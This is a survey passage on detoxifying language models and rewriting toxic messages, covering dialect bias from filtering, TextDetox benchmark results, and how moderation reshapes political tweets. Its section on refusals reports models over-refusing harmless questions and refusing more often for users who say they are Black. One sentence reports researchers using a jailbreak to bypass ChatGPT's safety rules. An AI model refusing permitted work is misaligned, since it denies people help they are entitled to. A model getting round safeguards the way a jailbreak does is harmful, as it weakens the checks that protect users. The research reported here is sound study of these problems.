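Welbl and colleagues found similar damage in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The strictest filter raised loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which multiplied perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5. Overall, this filter harmed the model about as much as shrinking it to a third of its size.

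Filtering also raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The table gives the loss before filtering, and in each row the group on the left had the larger increase.

| Test text | Harder hit | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences about actors | Women: 3.414 | Men: 3.412 |
| Wikipedia sentences about ethnic groups | Hispanic Americans: 3.46 | European Americans: 3.68 |
| Tweets | African American English: 5.53 | White-aligned English: 4.77 |

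Filtering widened an existing gap for tweets and introduced new gender and ethnic biases elsewhere. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about women and men equally well, and sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans.

Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but Perspective's toxicity scores matched their judgments less reliably as detoxification got stronger. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. In the most heavily filtered model, 30% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore have removed mentions of gay people and hardly any abuse.

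Perspective also rated continuations of tweets in African American English as more toxic than those of white-aligned tweets, both before and after filtering. Human raters found hardly any difference between the two sets of continuations.

An output filter can also introduce serious bias without raising the loss much. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's texts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 tokens and an acceptance rate of 1%, the limit is 0.046, which is barely noticeable. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything about actresses with little effect on the loss.

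### Whether current models have the same problem

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a leading 2026 model, with and without detoxification. Recent studies show that models still handle African American English worse, but they don't isolate the cause.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using tweets in the dialect and their translations into standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six rated "I'm going to stay in my room" a better continuation than "Imma stay in my room". Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for the dialect as for standard English. These ratios are far below 400, and GPT-2's was about three before detoxification. The remaining gap could simply reflect how little of the dialect is in the models' training data.

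The evidence of a problem is stronger for preference training. Many developers use a reward model, which scores possible answers in place of a human judge, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and on machine translations of them into African American English. On average, the reward models picked the better answer four percentage points less often in the dialect. In one case, a reward model correctly scored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above the answer "1234" when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when it was in dialect.

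All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream versions higher than those translated into the dialect, so training on their scores could teach a model to avoid the dialect. But clumsy translation may explain the lower scores. On pairs of texts written by people, only six reward models favoured mainstream English and nine favoured the dialect, though the models had to score these texts without a prompt. The loss of accuracy looks like a more reliable finding than the preference for mainstream English.

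Safety training may help in some respects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models gave simpler answers to questions in African American English than to the same questions in standard English. Removing a model's safeguards seemed to widen that difference.

Steering can also repair some of the damage. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated the average difference between a model's activations for dialect and for standard English, and added it to the activations as the model wrote. The models then chose the matching dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations, and judged the steered one a better match 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time.

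### Refusing harmless questions

Chatbots can also over-refuse, which means declining a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may not answer it. To measure this, researchers send a model harmless questions with alarming words and count the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 questions from a test called XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and also counts evasive answers as refusals.

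In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six current models on prompts from ten public tests in August 2026. The older over-refusal tests were close to saturated, with the models answering nearly all the questions. These tests have been public for years, so developers have had time to fix the mistakes they reveal.

Models still decline other questions. Jordan asked nine models for their opinion on which institution of a given kind deserves a particular criticism, using 60 questions that Anthropic's Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. When asked directly, Opus 5 fully answered 29% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Some caution is reasonable when an answer would accuse a real institution. The refusal rate in ordinary use should also be much lower, because these questions were chosen for provoking refusals, but nurses,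 novelists and moderators ask alarming questions more often than most people do.

A model can refuse less and still be safe. In *DART* (2026), a model left up to 38.1% of the prompts from HateCheck, a set of test sentences about hate speech, unanswered. After further training, it answered every prompt, and its answers were less toxic.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two models complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user claimed to be a Black man, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse than when he claimed to be white. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Prompts that only hinted at the user's identity through dialect led to fewer refusals than prompts that stated it.

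The researchers attribute the difference to safety training that makes models react to explicit mentions of race. However, about 98% of Gemma's refusals were indirect, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Some of these may have come from confusion about an unfinished sentence, although that wouldn't explain why Black users got more of them.

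## Rewriting a toxic message so that its meaning survives

Steering changes what a model writes, but people write abuse too, and some of it contains information worth keeping. A website can suggest a milder version before someone posts a message, and a browser extension can rewrite a posted message for the reader. Either way, a program has to take the abuse out of one particular message and leave the rest alone. The full procedure has five steps:

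1. Decide whether the message contains anything apart from abuse.
2. Locate the abusive words or the abusive claim.
3. Write one or more candidate versions.
4. Score each candidate for toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency.
5. Keep the best candidate, edit it, or reject them all and hide or delete the message.

Many systems skip the first step, and the simplest ones write a single candidate and never score it.

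### Four ways to write the new version

The comment about the broken streetlight began "You useless idiots have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March". The table gives invented examples of how each of the main methods might change it.

| Method | How it works | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | Removes every word on a list | "You useless have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March" |
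| Mask-and-fill | Blanks out suspicious words and has a model guess replacements | "You useless people have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March" |
| Model trained on pairs | Imitates people's rewrites of other toxic sentences | "You have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March" |
| Prompted language model | Follows a written instruction | "Could someone please look at the streetlight on Mill Road? It has been out since March" |

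Deletion fails here because the list contains "idiots" but not "useless". Adding "useless" would fix this comment, but the program would then also delete the word from "the new bulb is useless". Mask-and-fill keeps the sentence grammatical, but the model picks a word that fits the sentence, which may not be what the writer meant. The prompted model's version reads best, but it turns a complaint into a request and no longer blames anyone.

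Listing a message's toxic words in the prompt can reduce this kind of drift. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, identified these words using a lexicon and told the model to remove them but otherwise keep the meaning and style. Averaged over 15 languages, similarity between GPT-4.1 mini's rewrites and the originals rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but non-toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74, presumably because the model concentrated on the listed words and left other abuse in place.

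### Collecting pairs of sentences

A model that learns from pairs of toxic sentences and acceptable rewrites needs thousands of them. The best-known English collection, ParaDetox, has 19,744 pairs. Researchers built it in 2022 by dividing the work into three tasks. One worker rewrote a toxic sentence politely, or skipped it if that was impossible. Others then checked whether the two sentences meant the same and whether the new one was still offensive. A Russian collection has 12,206 pairs.

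Most other languages have far fewer. A multilingual successor provides 400 training pairs and 600 test sentences in each of nine languages, including English and Russian. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues added 600 test pairs each in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for the 2025 TextDetox competition (*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

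In these collections, any obscenity counts as toxic, even in a sentence about loving a film. A model trained on them therefore learns to remove friendly swearing along with insults, and it also learns the annotators' habits. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) point out in *DetoxLLM* that the English pairs often differ only by the deletion of a strong word. The TextDetox organisers told their annotators to delete words only as a last resort.

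Even careful human rewriting loses some of the original message. The French annotator, a linguist, wrote all 600 rewrites by hand because drafts from language models had biased the results in early trials. When a language model compared the rewrites with the originals, it rated 24% as less emotionally intense and about 3% as missing content.

Chatbots can also generate pairs, but they often refuse to handle toxic text. Khondaker and colleagues got around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass ChatGPT's safety rules, and used it to generate toxic versions of harmless sentences and harmless versions of toxic ones.

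### The joint score

A rewrite has to be harmless, faithful and readable, so researchers usually combine three measures into a joint score, J:

J = (1/n) Σ (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the three for each sentence and then averages the products over all n sentences. Here is the calculation for three versions of the streetlight comment, with invented values:

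| Version | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Let's all be kind to one another." | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "You have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March, and my mother fell there last night. That is incompetent." | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the scores means that good results on some measures can't make up for a very bad result on another. It also matters that the scores are multiplied for each sentence before they are averaged. Suppose a program leaves half of all insults unchanged and replaces the other half with the platitude about kindness. Its average non-toxicity is 0.5 and its average similarity is 0.65, which multiply to 0.325. But each unchanged insult scores 0 and each platitude scores 0.3, so the joint score is only 0.15, which better reflects how useless the program is.

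The score treats a loss of meaning and remaining abuse as equally bad, so a version with a non-toxicity of 0.85 and perfect similarity would also score 0.85. Khondaker and colleagues compared a model trained on ParaDetox with one trained on their ChatGPT pairs, using messages from websites that were absent from the training data. The first made 68% of messages harmless, with a similarity of 0.82, and the second made 75% harmless, with a similarity of 0.68. Their joint scores were almost the same, at 0.503 and 0.507, but a newspaper that wants to preserve readers' opinions would probably prefer the first model, and a children's forum the second.

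Similarity is also a crude measure of meaning. Replacing "March" with "May" in the streetlight comment would barely change its embedding, but it would shorten the delay the comment describes by two months. Similarity scores also favor keeping the original claim, so a hateful claim rewritten in polite words can get a high joint score if the classifier mainly detects rude vocabulary.

### The results of TextDetox 2025

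Real classifiers give even an unchanged insult a score above zero. The TextDetox organisers tested a program that copies every toxic message unchanged, and its joint score averaged 0.475 in the nine languages with training pairs.

| Method | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.822 |
| Overall winner, based on Gemma 3 | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.734 |
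| mT0, trained on pairs | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.708 |
| Word deletion | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.473 |
| Translation into English, rewriting and translation back | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.684 |
| Copying the message unchanged | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.353 |

In English, the unchanged copies averaged 0.53 for non-toxicity, 0.89 for similarity and 0.74 for fluency. Non-toxicity was this high apparently because the classifier missed much of the abuse. Similarity was below 1 because the organisers combined each version's similarity to the original with its similarity to the human rewrite. GPT-4's score of 0.637 is therefore less impressive than it would be if unchanged messages scored 0. In Amharic, unchanged messages scored 0.461, higher than GPT-4's 0.412.

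Training on pairs of toxic messages and their rewrites helped in the languages that had such pairs. In those languages, mT0, a multilingual model smaller than GPT-4, beat GPT-4 by about four points. GPT-4 was slightly ahead in the other six languages, probably because it had seen more text in them during pretraining.

The scoring partly explains the gap between people and machines. Each human rewrite was compared with itself as the reference, which raised its similarity score. The organisers also gave full marks for non-toxicity to the human rewrites and to anything the classifier found less toxic than the reference. They therefore ran a second evaluation, in which a version of Llama 3.1 trained on human ratings scored toxicity and similarity for 100 messages per language. People still came first on average across the nine languages, but only by 0.822 to 0.812 over the best team, and several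 systems beat them in English.

The two evaluations also rank methods differently. On English, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.688 in the first, below mT0's 0.727. In the second it scored 0.893, above mT0's 0.843 and the human rewrites' 0.846. The main reason was o3-mini's similarity score, which was 0.77 with embeddings and nearly 1 with the Llama judge. The embeddings may have lowered scores for harmless rewording, or the judge may have scored similarity too high because most of the ratings it was trained on were favourable.

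Both evaluations are weak at measuring fluency. The organisers tried using language models to judge it, but none correlated well with human ratings (the correlations were below 0.35), so they kept an automatic measure designed for translations.

### Deleting words in Tatar

Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, was among the hardest languages in the competition. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the competition's 600 messages and on 701 new ones. They found that plain word deletion was surprisingly hard to beat in Tatar.

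| Method | Competition messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| Word deletion | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

On the competition messages, deletion beat both GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 removed more of the toxicity than deletion did (0.90 compared with 0.78) but changed the messages much more (a similarity of 0.73 compared with 0.90). The researchers suspect that the models were too weak in Tatar, especially slang, to make small changes. Newer models may be better at it. On the new messages, both models beat deletion easily.

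Deletion scores well, but it usually isn't what a person would do. When the annotators rewrote the 701 new messages, they only deleted words in 60, only reworded in 607, and did both in 34.

The researchers built their own system, Tatoxa, despite the shortage of Tatar pairs. They translated Russian pairs into Tatar, kept about 38,000 that had survived translation well, and trained three versions of mT0 on them. Each version writes 60 candidates per message, and Tatoxa picks the one of the 180 that best combines non-toxicity and similarity. Its lead may come partly from making this choice with the same kind of toxicity classifier and the same embedding model that later calculate the joint score.

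The study's handling of spelling is worth copying. Many Tatar speakers type with a Russian keyboard and replace the missing Tatar letters with similar Russian ones. The annotators wrote two versions of such messages, one in the writer's spelling and one in standard spelling, and the researchers told the prompted models not to correct mistakes. Most detoxification studies ignore whether a rewrite also standardises the writer's language.

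### Learning from a score

A model can learn to rewrite toxic messages by trial and error as well as by imitating example pairs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, combine both in a method called GEM. They first train a model on a small set of good pairs, then have it write several versions of each toxic message in a set that has no rewrites. A program scores the versions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers report better results than earlier methods, using far fewer pairs.

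The reward in *Text Detoxification* is a sum:

R = λ × non-toxicity + similarity

Here λ (lambda) sets how much non-toxicity counts. With λ = 1, the unchanged insult from the earlier table would score 0 + 1 = 1, the platitude 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the careful rewrite 1.85. With λ = 0.5, they would score 1, 0.8 and 1.35. The careful rewrite scores highest both times. But when the model can't produce one, λ determines whether training pushes it towards leaving the insult unchanged or writing a platitude. With these invented values, training favours the insult when λ is below 0.7 and the platitude when λ is above it.

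Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, applied the same idea to whole arguments. Their reward combines scores from two classifiers, one for how appropriate the new argument is and one for how much content it keeps. A penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before training makes it harder to get high scores with strange text.

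Rewriting a whole argument gives the model more freedom than rewriting a single sentence. It can cut a digression or add a phrase that makes a demand sound more reasonable. Ziegenbein, who works at the German research centre L3S, says in the centre's article *Polite with AI* that the rewritten arguments were much more appropriate and stayed surprisingly close to the originals. The model did poorly with very short or very abusive arguments, and the team suggests that removing those might make more sense. The team also asks whether a platform may rephrase what people write without their consent. Showing the writer a draft to accept or edit would avoid that problem, at least for people willing to read it.

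### Messages that are nothing but abuse

"You are a worthless idiot" has no harmless version with the same meaning. A program that must produce one will either leave the insult in or invent something else for the writer to say. Such messages are common in the places that researchers collect toxic text from:

- Of 3,488 potentially toxic sentences from a Japanese message board, an annotator could rewrite 600. Most of the others were entirely abusive, and the rest weren't toxic.
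- In a collection of French Reddit comments, Llama 3.1 judged about half of the highly toxic sentences impossible to rewrite, and 22% of the moderately toxic ones.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, had already filtered out hate speech and personal attacks when their annotators started on 5,132 Chinese messages. The annotators still discarded 2,856 of them (56%) as too toxic.

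These proportions don't apply to the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately looked for abuse and the Japanese board is anonymous. But they affect how to interpret the competition results. The test sets contain messages that someone had already managed to rewrite, so a joint score is weak evidence of how well a program would handle everything a moderator sees.

Researchers have tried two ways of dealing with the rest. DetoxLLM always writes a harmless version, then runs a second classifier to check it against the original and warns the user if the meaning may have changed. The paper's example of an ordinary rewrite suggests that this check needs to be strict. The original comment uses an obscenity and a slur to call the staff of the TSA, the American airport security agency, thieves. The rewrite calls them "incredibly frustrating and unprofessional", a much less serious accusation.

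Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, decide before rewriting. In their method, DID, a language model rejects a comment if it fails any of three tests:

- Is the comment deeply malicious? A threat to break someone's legs is still a threat in polite language, and rewriting it as an expression of annoyance would hide it from the person in danger.
- Would removing the abuse destroy the main point? "You are a worthless idiot" fails this test.
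- Is the comment empty to begin with? Spam and gibberish fail, and a site can simply delete them.

DID rewrites the remaining comments and scores the results with a toxicity detector. If a rewrite still scores too high, DID returns it to the model, which either tries again or marks the comment for removal.

The researchers tested it on comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social network where two of them work. "Overall success" in the table includes comments that a method correctly rejected.

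| Method | Successful rewrites | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| MaRCo, a mask-and-fill method | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| DetoxLLM | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, simple prompt | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to reason step by step | 54.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DID | 73.0% | 92.3% |

The comparison somewhat favours DID. The simple prompt did not let the model reject comments, so every comment apparently counted in its success rate. DID's rate for successful rewrites leaves out the comments it rejected, which were presumably the hardest. In a separate test with Llama 3.3, adding only the three questions raised overall success from 47.8% to 69.4%, but successful rewrites rose only from 47.8% to 49.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from correctly rejecting comments rather than rewriting them. That is still useful to a site, since a bad rewrite may be worse than deleting the comment.

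Repeated rewriting can also lose some of the original meaning. One comment in the paper complains that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that nobody needs a Harvard diploma to get married. The first rewrite, "Women tend to overvalue Ivy League credentials", failed the toxicity check. The version that passed is about "some individuals" and no longer mentions women. A site that forbids sexist generalisations may consider this a success, but readers would not know that the commenter was talking about women. The check that triggers another attempt measures only toxicity, so it does not prevent this loss of meaning.

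### Missing anger

A customer whose parcel is a week late may call the delivery service trash. If a program turns this into a polite enquiry, the agent who reads it may not realise that the customer is furious. Wang, Liu and colleagues built ToxiRewriteCN to test whether models can remove the abuse from a message and keep the emotion. It contains 1,556 Chinese messages with rewrites that do this.

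They had 17 models rewrite the messages and trained a classifier to sort the results into three groups: still toxic, harmless with the original tone, and too polite. These are five of the models, along with the embedding similarity between their rewrites and the originals.

| Model | Still toxic | Harmless, tone kept | Too polite | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 67% | 15% | 0.94 |
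| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 59% | 5% | 0.96 |
| OpenAI o1 | 39% | 57% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 43% | 22% | 0.93 |

The best of the five models kept the tone and removed the abuse only two-thirds of the time. Models that were seldom too polite usually left in more toxicity. Llama 3 8B had both problems. All five had nearly the same similarity scores, so a researcher who looked only at similarity would miss that one model was too polite four times as often as another.

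These models date from 2024 and 2025. The classifier learned from the same small collection, so it probably disagrees with the annotators on some messages. The models had the most trouble with conversations, where a mild reply can be cruel because of what came before it. Fewer than 56% of the conversation rewrites by GPT-4o and Qwen-Max passed the toxicity check, but the collection contains only about 34 conversations of this kind.

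Researchers asked annotators which rewrite better preserved the writer's intent, one that kept the angry tone or a polite one. In 100 comparisons, annotators chose the rewrite that kept the tone 79 times and the polite one 21 times. The result shows that politeness changes the message, but it doesn't show which version a customer service agent would rather read.

### Insults that express an opinion

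Removing an insult can also remove the writer's position. In an Arabic example from *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes a statement that the other person is the one "behaving in an unacceptable manner". This rewrite still shows that the speaker is returning an accusation, whereas deleting "dog" and "pig" would have left "No, you are the, you". But it also adds a claim about behaviour that the original didn't make. An example in the prompt for the Tatar study changes the meaning more, replacing "What a fool you are!" with "You're mistaken!", which turns an attack on a person into a disagreement about facts.

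El-Haj had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in four varieties of the language: Modern Standard Arabic, which people use in formal writing, and the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects. Three native speakers then checked all the rewrites of 300 posts.

| | Abuse removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 93% | 93% | 12% |
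| Gemini, dialects | 92% | 89–92% | 14–18% |
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87% | 86% | 13% |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87–88% | 92% | 24–25% |

El-Haj concludes that GPT-5's additions mostly supplement the meaning without altering it, because the annotators usually said that the meaning survived. This reading of the ratings is reasonable, but an addition matters more when the message is posted under someone's name. People would have good reason to object if a quarter of their rewritten posts contained something they never wrote, even if they agreed with it.

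Whether a post was rewritten in standard Arabic or in dialect affected its tone. Sentiment classifiers rated 72–75% of the original posts as negative. The share fell to 49–60% when the posts were rewritten in standard Arabic, but stayed at 65–74% when they were rewritten in the dialects. The classifiers may partly have been reacting to the formal style. Still, a platform that rewrites everything in standard Arabic would remove its users' dialect and could make them seem calmer than they are.

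Embedding similarity hardly reflected any of this, averaging between 0.92 and 0.93 for both models and all four varieties. El-Haj warns that a high score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite keeps sarcasm, humour or a subtle opinion. For messages where these matter, someone who knows the language has to compare the original and the rewrite.

### Hostility that survives in mild words

A rewrite can pass a toxicity check and still do harm, as when HSPD only made the conspiracy theory more polite. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious example in the summaries that chatbots use to remember long conversations.

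GPT-4o mini played all the participants in 200 simulated Reddit-style discussions. Each discussion ran twice, with a hostile first response in one version and a constructive one in the other, and everything else stayed the same. Later participants were not told to be rude. They saw a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering.

The summaries of the hostile discussions looked harmless on Detoxify, averaging 0.09, with none reaching the threshold of 0.5. Yet the replies that followed them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions. Some of this difference came from the message that participants could still see, but the gap was still about 0.10 when they saw only the summary.

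Cleaning the finished summaries reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.086, because a program that detects toxic text finds little to clean in a mild summary. Rewriting each toxic message *before* the model summarised it reduced the gap to less than 0.001. The order of the two steps therefore matters a great deal for a developer whose chatbot keeps such notes.

Whether the summaries were at fault is less clear. In the paper's example, a summary passes on hostility by reporting that a discussion "has become heated", which is accurate and useful to anyone about to join in. Leaving that out would make the summary safer for the next chatbot but less truthful. The same conflict arises with single messages. If the writer's anger is part of the meaning, a faithful rewrite has to convey it, and some readers will respond angrily.

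The effect also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 in place of GPT-4o mini, the gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning. The conversations were between chatbots, which may copy the mood of a summary more or less readily than people do.

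## Removing or rewriting posts in public discussion

Deleting every comment above a toxicity threshold can change what a discussion is about, even though deleting a single comment affects only its writer and a few readers. Suppose residents post 1,000 comments on the town council's page, and ten are about a broken streetlight on Mill Road. Six of those ten are abusive, because people are angry about a fall there, compared with only 24 of the other 990. A filter that removes all 30 abusive comments takes away 3% of the discussion but 60% of the comments about the light. A councillor who then reads the page could easily conclude that few residents care about the light.

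Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this kind of change in American political debate on Twitter (now X). They point out that it would happen even if everyone agreed about which posts were toxic and the software never made a mistake, because people are ruder about some subjects than others.

### Five million political tweets

The researchers wanted tweets from ordinary users, not just from people who used certain keywords. They started with a list of accounts that others had compiled by generating random user numbers and keeping those belonging to people in the United States. In early 2022, 432,882 of the 498,901 accounts were still active, and their owners had posted about 400 million tweets since 2014. The researchers dropped retweets and tweets in other languages, trained a classifier to pick out political tweets, and drew five million of those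 at random. In a test, 87% of the tweets the classifier picked were political, and it found 81% of all the political tweets.

They then used BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, to turn each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers. The embeddings form a cloud of points in which tweets with similar meanings are close together. If a filter removes many tweets about one subject, the cloud thins out in that region.

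To compare the cloud before and after filtering, the researchers used the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D = ⅛ (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>) + ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σ<sub>1</sub> × det Σ<sub>2</sub>))

Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the centres of the cloud before and after filtering. Σ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> describe how widely the points spread in each direction, and Σ is their average. The distance is 0 if the centre and spread stay the same. The first part of the formula grows when the centre moves, and the second part grows when the spread changes.

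Suppose each embedding were a single number, with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. If filtering moves the average to 0.1 and cuts the variance to 0.8, the first part is 0.0014 and the second is 0.0031, and the distance is their sum, 0.0045.

The researchers scored every tweet with Perspective and removed those above various thresholds. For comparison, they removed the same number at random, to check whether shrinking the collection was enough to increase the distance. Random deletion left the distance near zero, whereas removing toxic tweets increased it, and lower thresholds increased it more.

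At a threshold of 0.8, the distance was about 0.07, which means the two clouds overlap by about 93%. (The paper's text gives the distance as 0.7, but its graphs show a tenth of that.) This distance is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the effects of other deletions.

| What they removed | Share of tweets removed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 3% | About 0 |
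| Tweets scoring above 0.8 for toxicity | 3% | About 0.07 |
| Four topics chosen at random | 6% | About 0.07 |
| The most unusual tweets | 3% | About five times as large as for toxic tweets |

For the third row, a program sorted the tweets into 67 topics, such as vaccines, taxes and Syria. The researchers removed between one and five topics at random, repeated this 25 times for each number, and averaged the results. Filtering out toxic tweets changed the content about as much as removing four of the 67 topics, but it removed half as many tweets, so each deletion had about twice the effect.

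The filter removed a small share of the tweets in many topics. The combined change was about as large as if four whole topics had been removed, but even in the topic it affected most, roughly nine in ten tweets remained.

The filter removed a larger share of tweets insulting politicians than of tweets on any other topic, and it also removed many about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement. Excluding the insults topic barely changed the results. The removal of tweets about racism is worrying because people who describe racist abuse often quote it. Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that both human moderators and software wrongly silence people who share such experiences.

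About 96% of the distance came from a change in spread and only 4% from a shift in the centre. The average tweet stayed much the same, but the remaining tweets were more alike. Habibi and colleagues see this as a loss of diversity, because tweets far from the centre express things that people seldom say. Some of those tweets may be rare opinions and others merely inventive insults, but the distance doesn't measure that difference.

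Simpler measures would have missed the change. The average similarity between pairs of tweets barely changed, because 97% of the tweets remained. Counting topics can miss an even larger change. If the tweets in every debate were split evenly between two sides, such as supporters and opponents of gun control, a censor could delete one side of every debate without changing any topic's share of the tweets.

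The results were similar with three other embedding models and two other toxicity detectors. Giving more weight to widely retweeted posts made little difference, and German and Italian tweets showed the same effect.

### Rude words or sore subjects

Removing toxic tweets could change the cloud of tweet embeddings for two reasons. Swearing affects a tweet's embedding, so removing tweets full of swearing would shift the cloud even if they covered the same subjects as the rest. Few people would mind losing the swearing. But if people mostly swear about certain subjects, the filter also removes discussion of those subjects. Habibi and colleagues used three tests to separate the two effects.

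In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. The researchers prompted it to make minimal changes and keep each tweet's content, style and tone. The average toxicity of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The researchers then compared deleting the toxic tweets with replacing them. Both remove the rude wording, but replacing the tweets changed the cloud less, so some of the change caused by deletion must have come from lost content.

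The second test removed toxic wording from the embeddings. The researchers calculated how the embeddings of highly toxic tweets changed when the model rewrote the tweets, identified the ten main directions of that change, and ignored any differences along them. A rude complaint and its polite version then have nearly the same embedding. Deleting the toxic tweets still produced a substantial distance, though somewhat smaller than before.

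For the third test, they started with a collection in which the model had already rewritten all the toxic tweets, and then deleted those rewrites. Deleting polite tweets can't remove much rude wording, so the change had to come mainly from losing their content. The distance was almost the same as in the second test.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second test used the same rewrites to decide which directions to ignore. However, another method of removing toxicity from the embeddings gave similar results. There is good evidence that deletion removes subjects as well as swearing. It is less certain how much of the change comes from losing subjects and how much from losing swearing, because GPT-4o mini may have altered the content of some tweets while cleaning up their wording.

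### How much rewriting saved

Rewriting preserved more of the debate when the threshold was low. The highest-scoring tweets often contained little except insults, so rewriting them changed the cloud nearly as much as deleting them. Tweets scoring closer to 0.5 were more likely to contain other content worth keeping.

The benefit of rewriting also varied by topic. In the topics where rewriting helped most, deletion changed the content about 1.6 times as much as rewriting did. Rewriting helped least where a large share of the tweets were toxic and the toxic words were central to how people discussed the subject.

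Embeddings of the rewritten tweets were very close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.97. As with the scores for single messages, this figure conceals some odd results:

- A tweet that called Muhammad a paedophile, a rapist and a murderer became a statement that people have described him in various ways, "including controversial ones". The accusation has gone, and so has nearly everything else.
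- A tweet that sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews kept the sarcasm. The model replaced only the open abuse at the end, with "I have strong feelings about this topic."
- A tweet that swore at the 60 million Americans who had voted for something its writer called racist and hateful now ends "I strongly disagree with you." This one keeps the point, though not the fury.

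A moderator would probably want to delete the second tweet however politely it was worded. Habibi and colleagues accept that some posts, including threats and defamation, cannot be made acceptable by rewriting, and that rewriting only reduces the conflict between cleaning up a debate and preserving it.

They also tried to predict whether anyone would read the rewrites, and their models estimated that the rewrites would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals. This is weak evidence, because nobody posted the rewrites and the main model explained only 28% of the variation in likes and 41% in retweets.

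### People who had already left

The distance uses the original tweets as its baseline, so it can't account for what abuse had already kept people from writing. *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, a report by the free-expression group PEN America, cites a 2021 survey in which 41% of Americans said they had experienced online harassment. In a 2022 study of women journalists, the figure was 73%. Some targets of abuse censor themselves or leave a platform.

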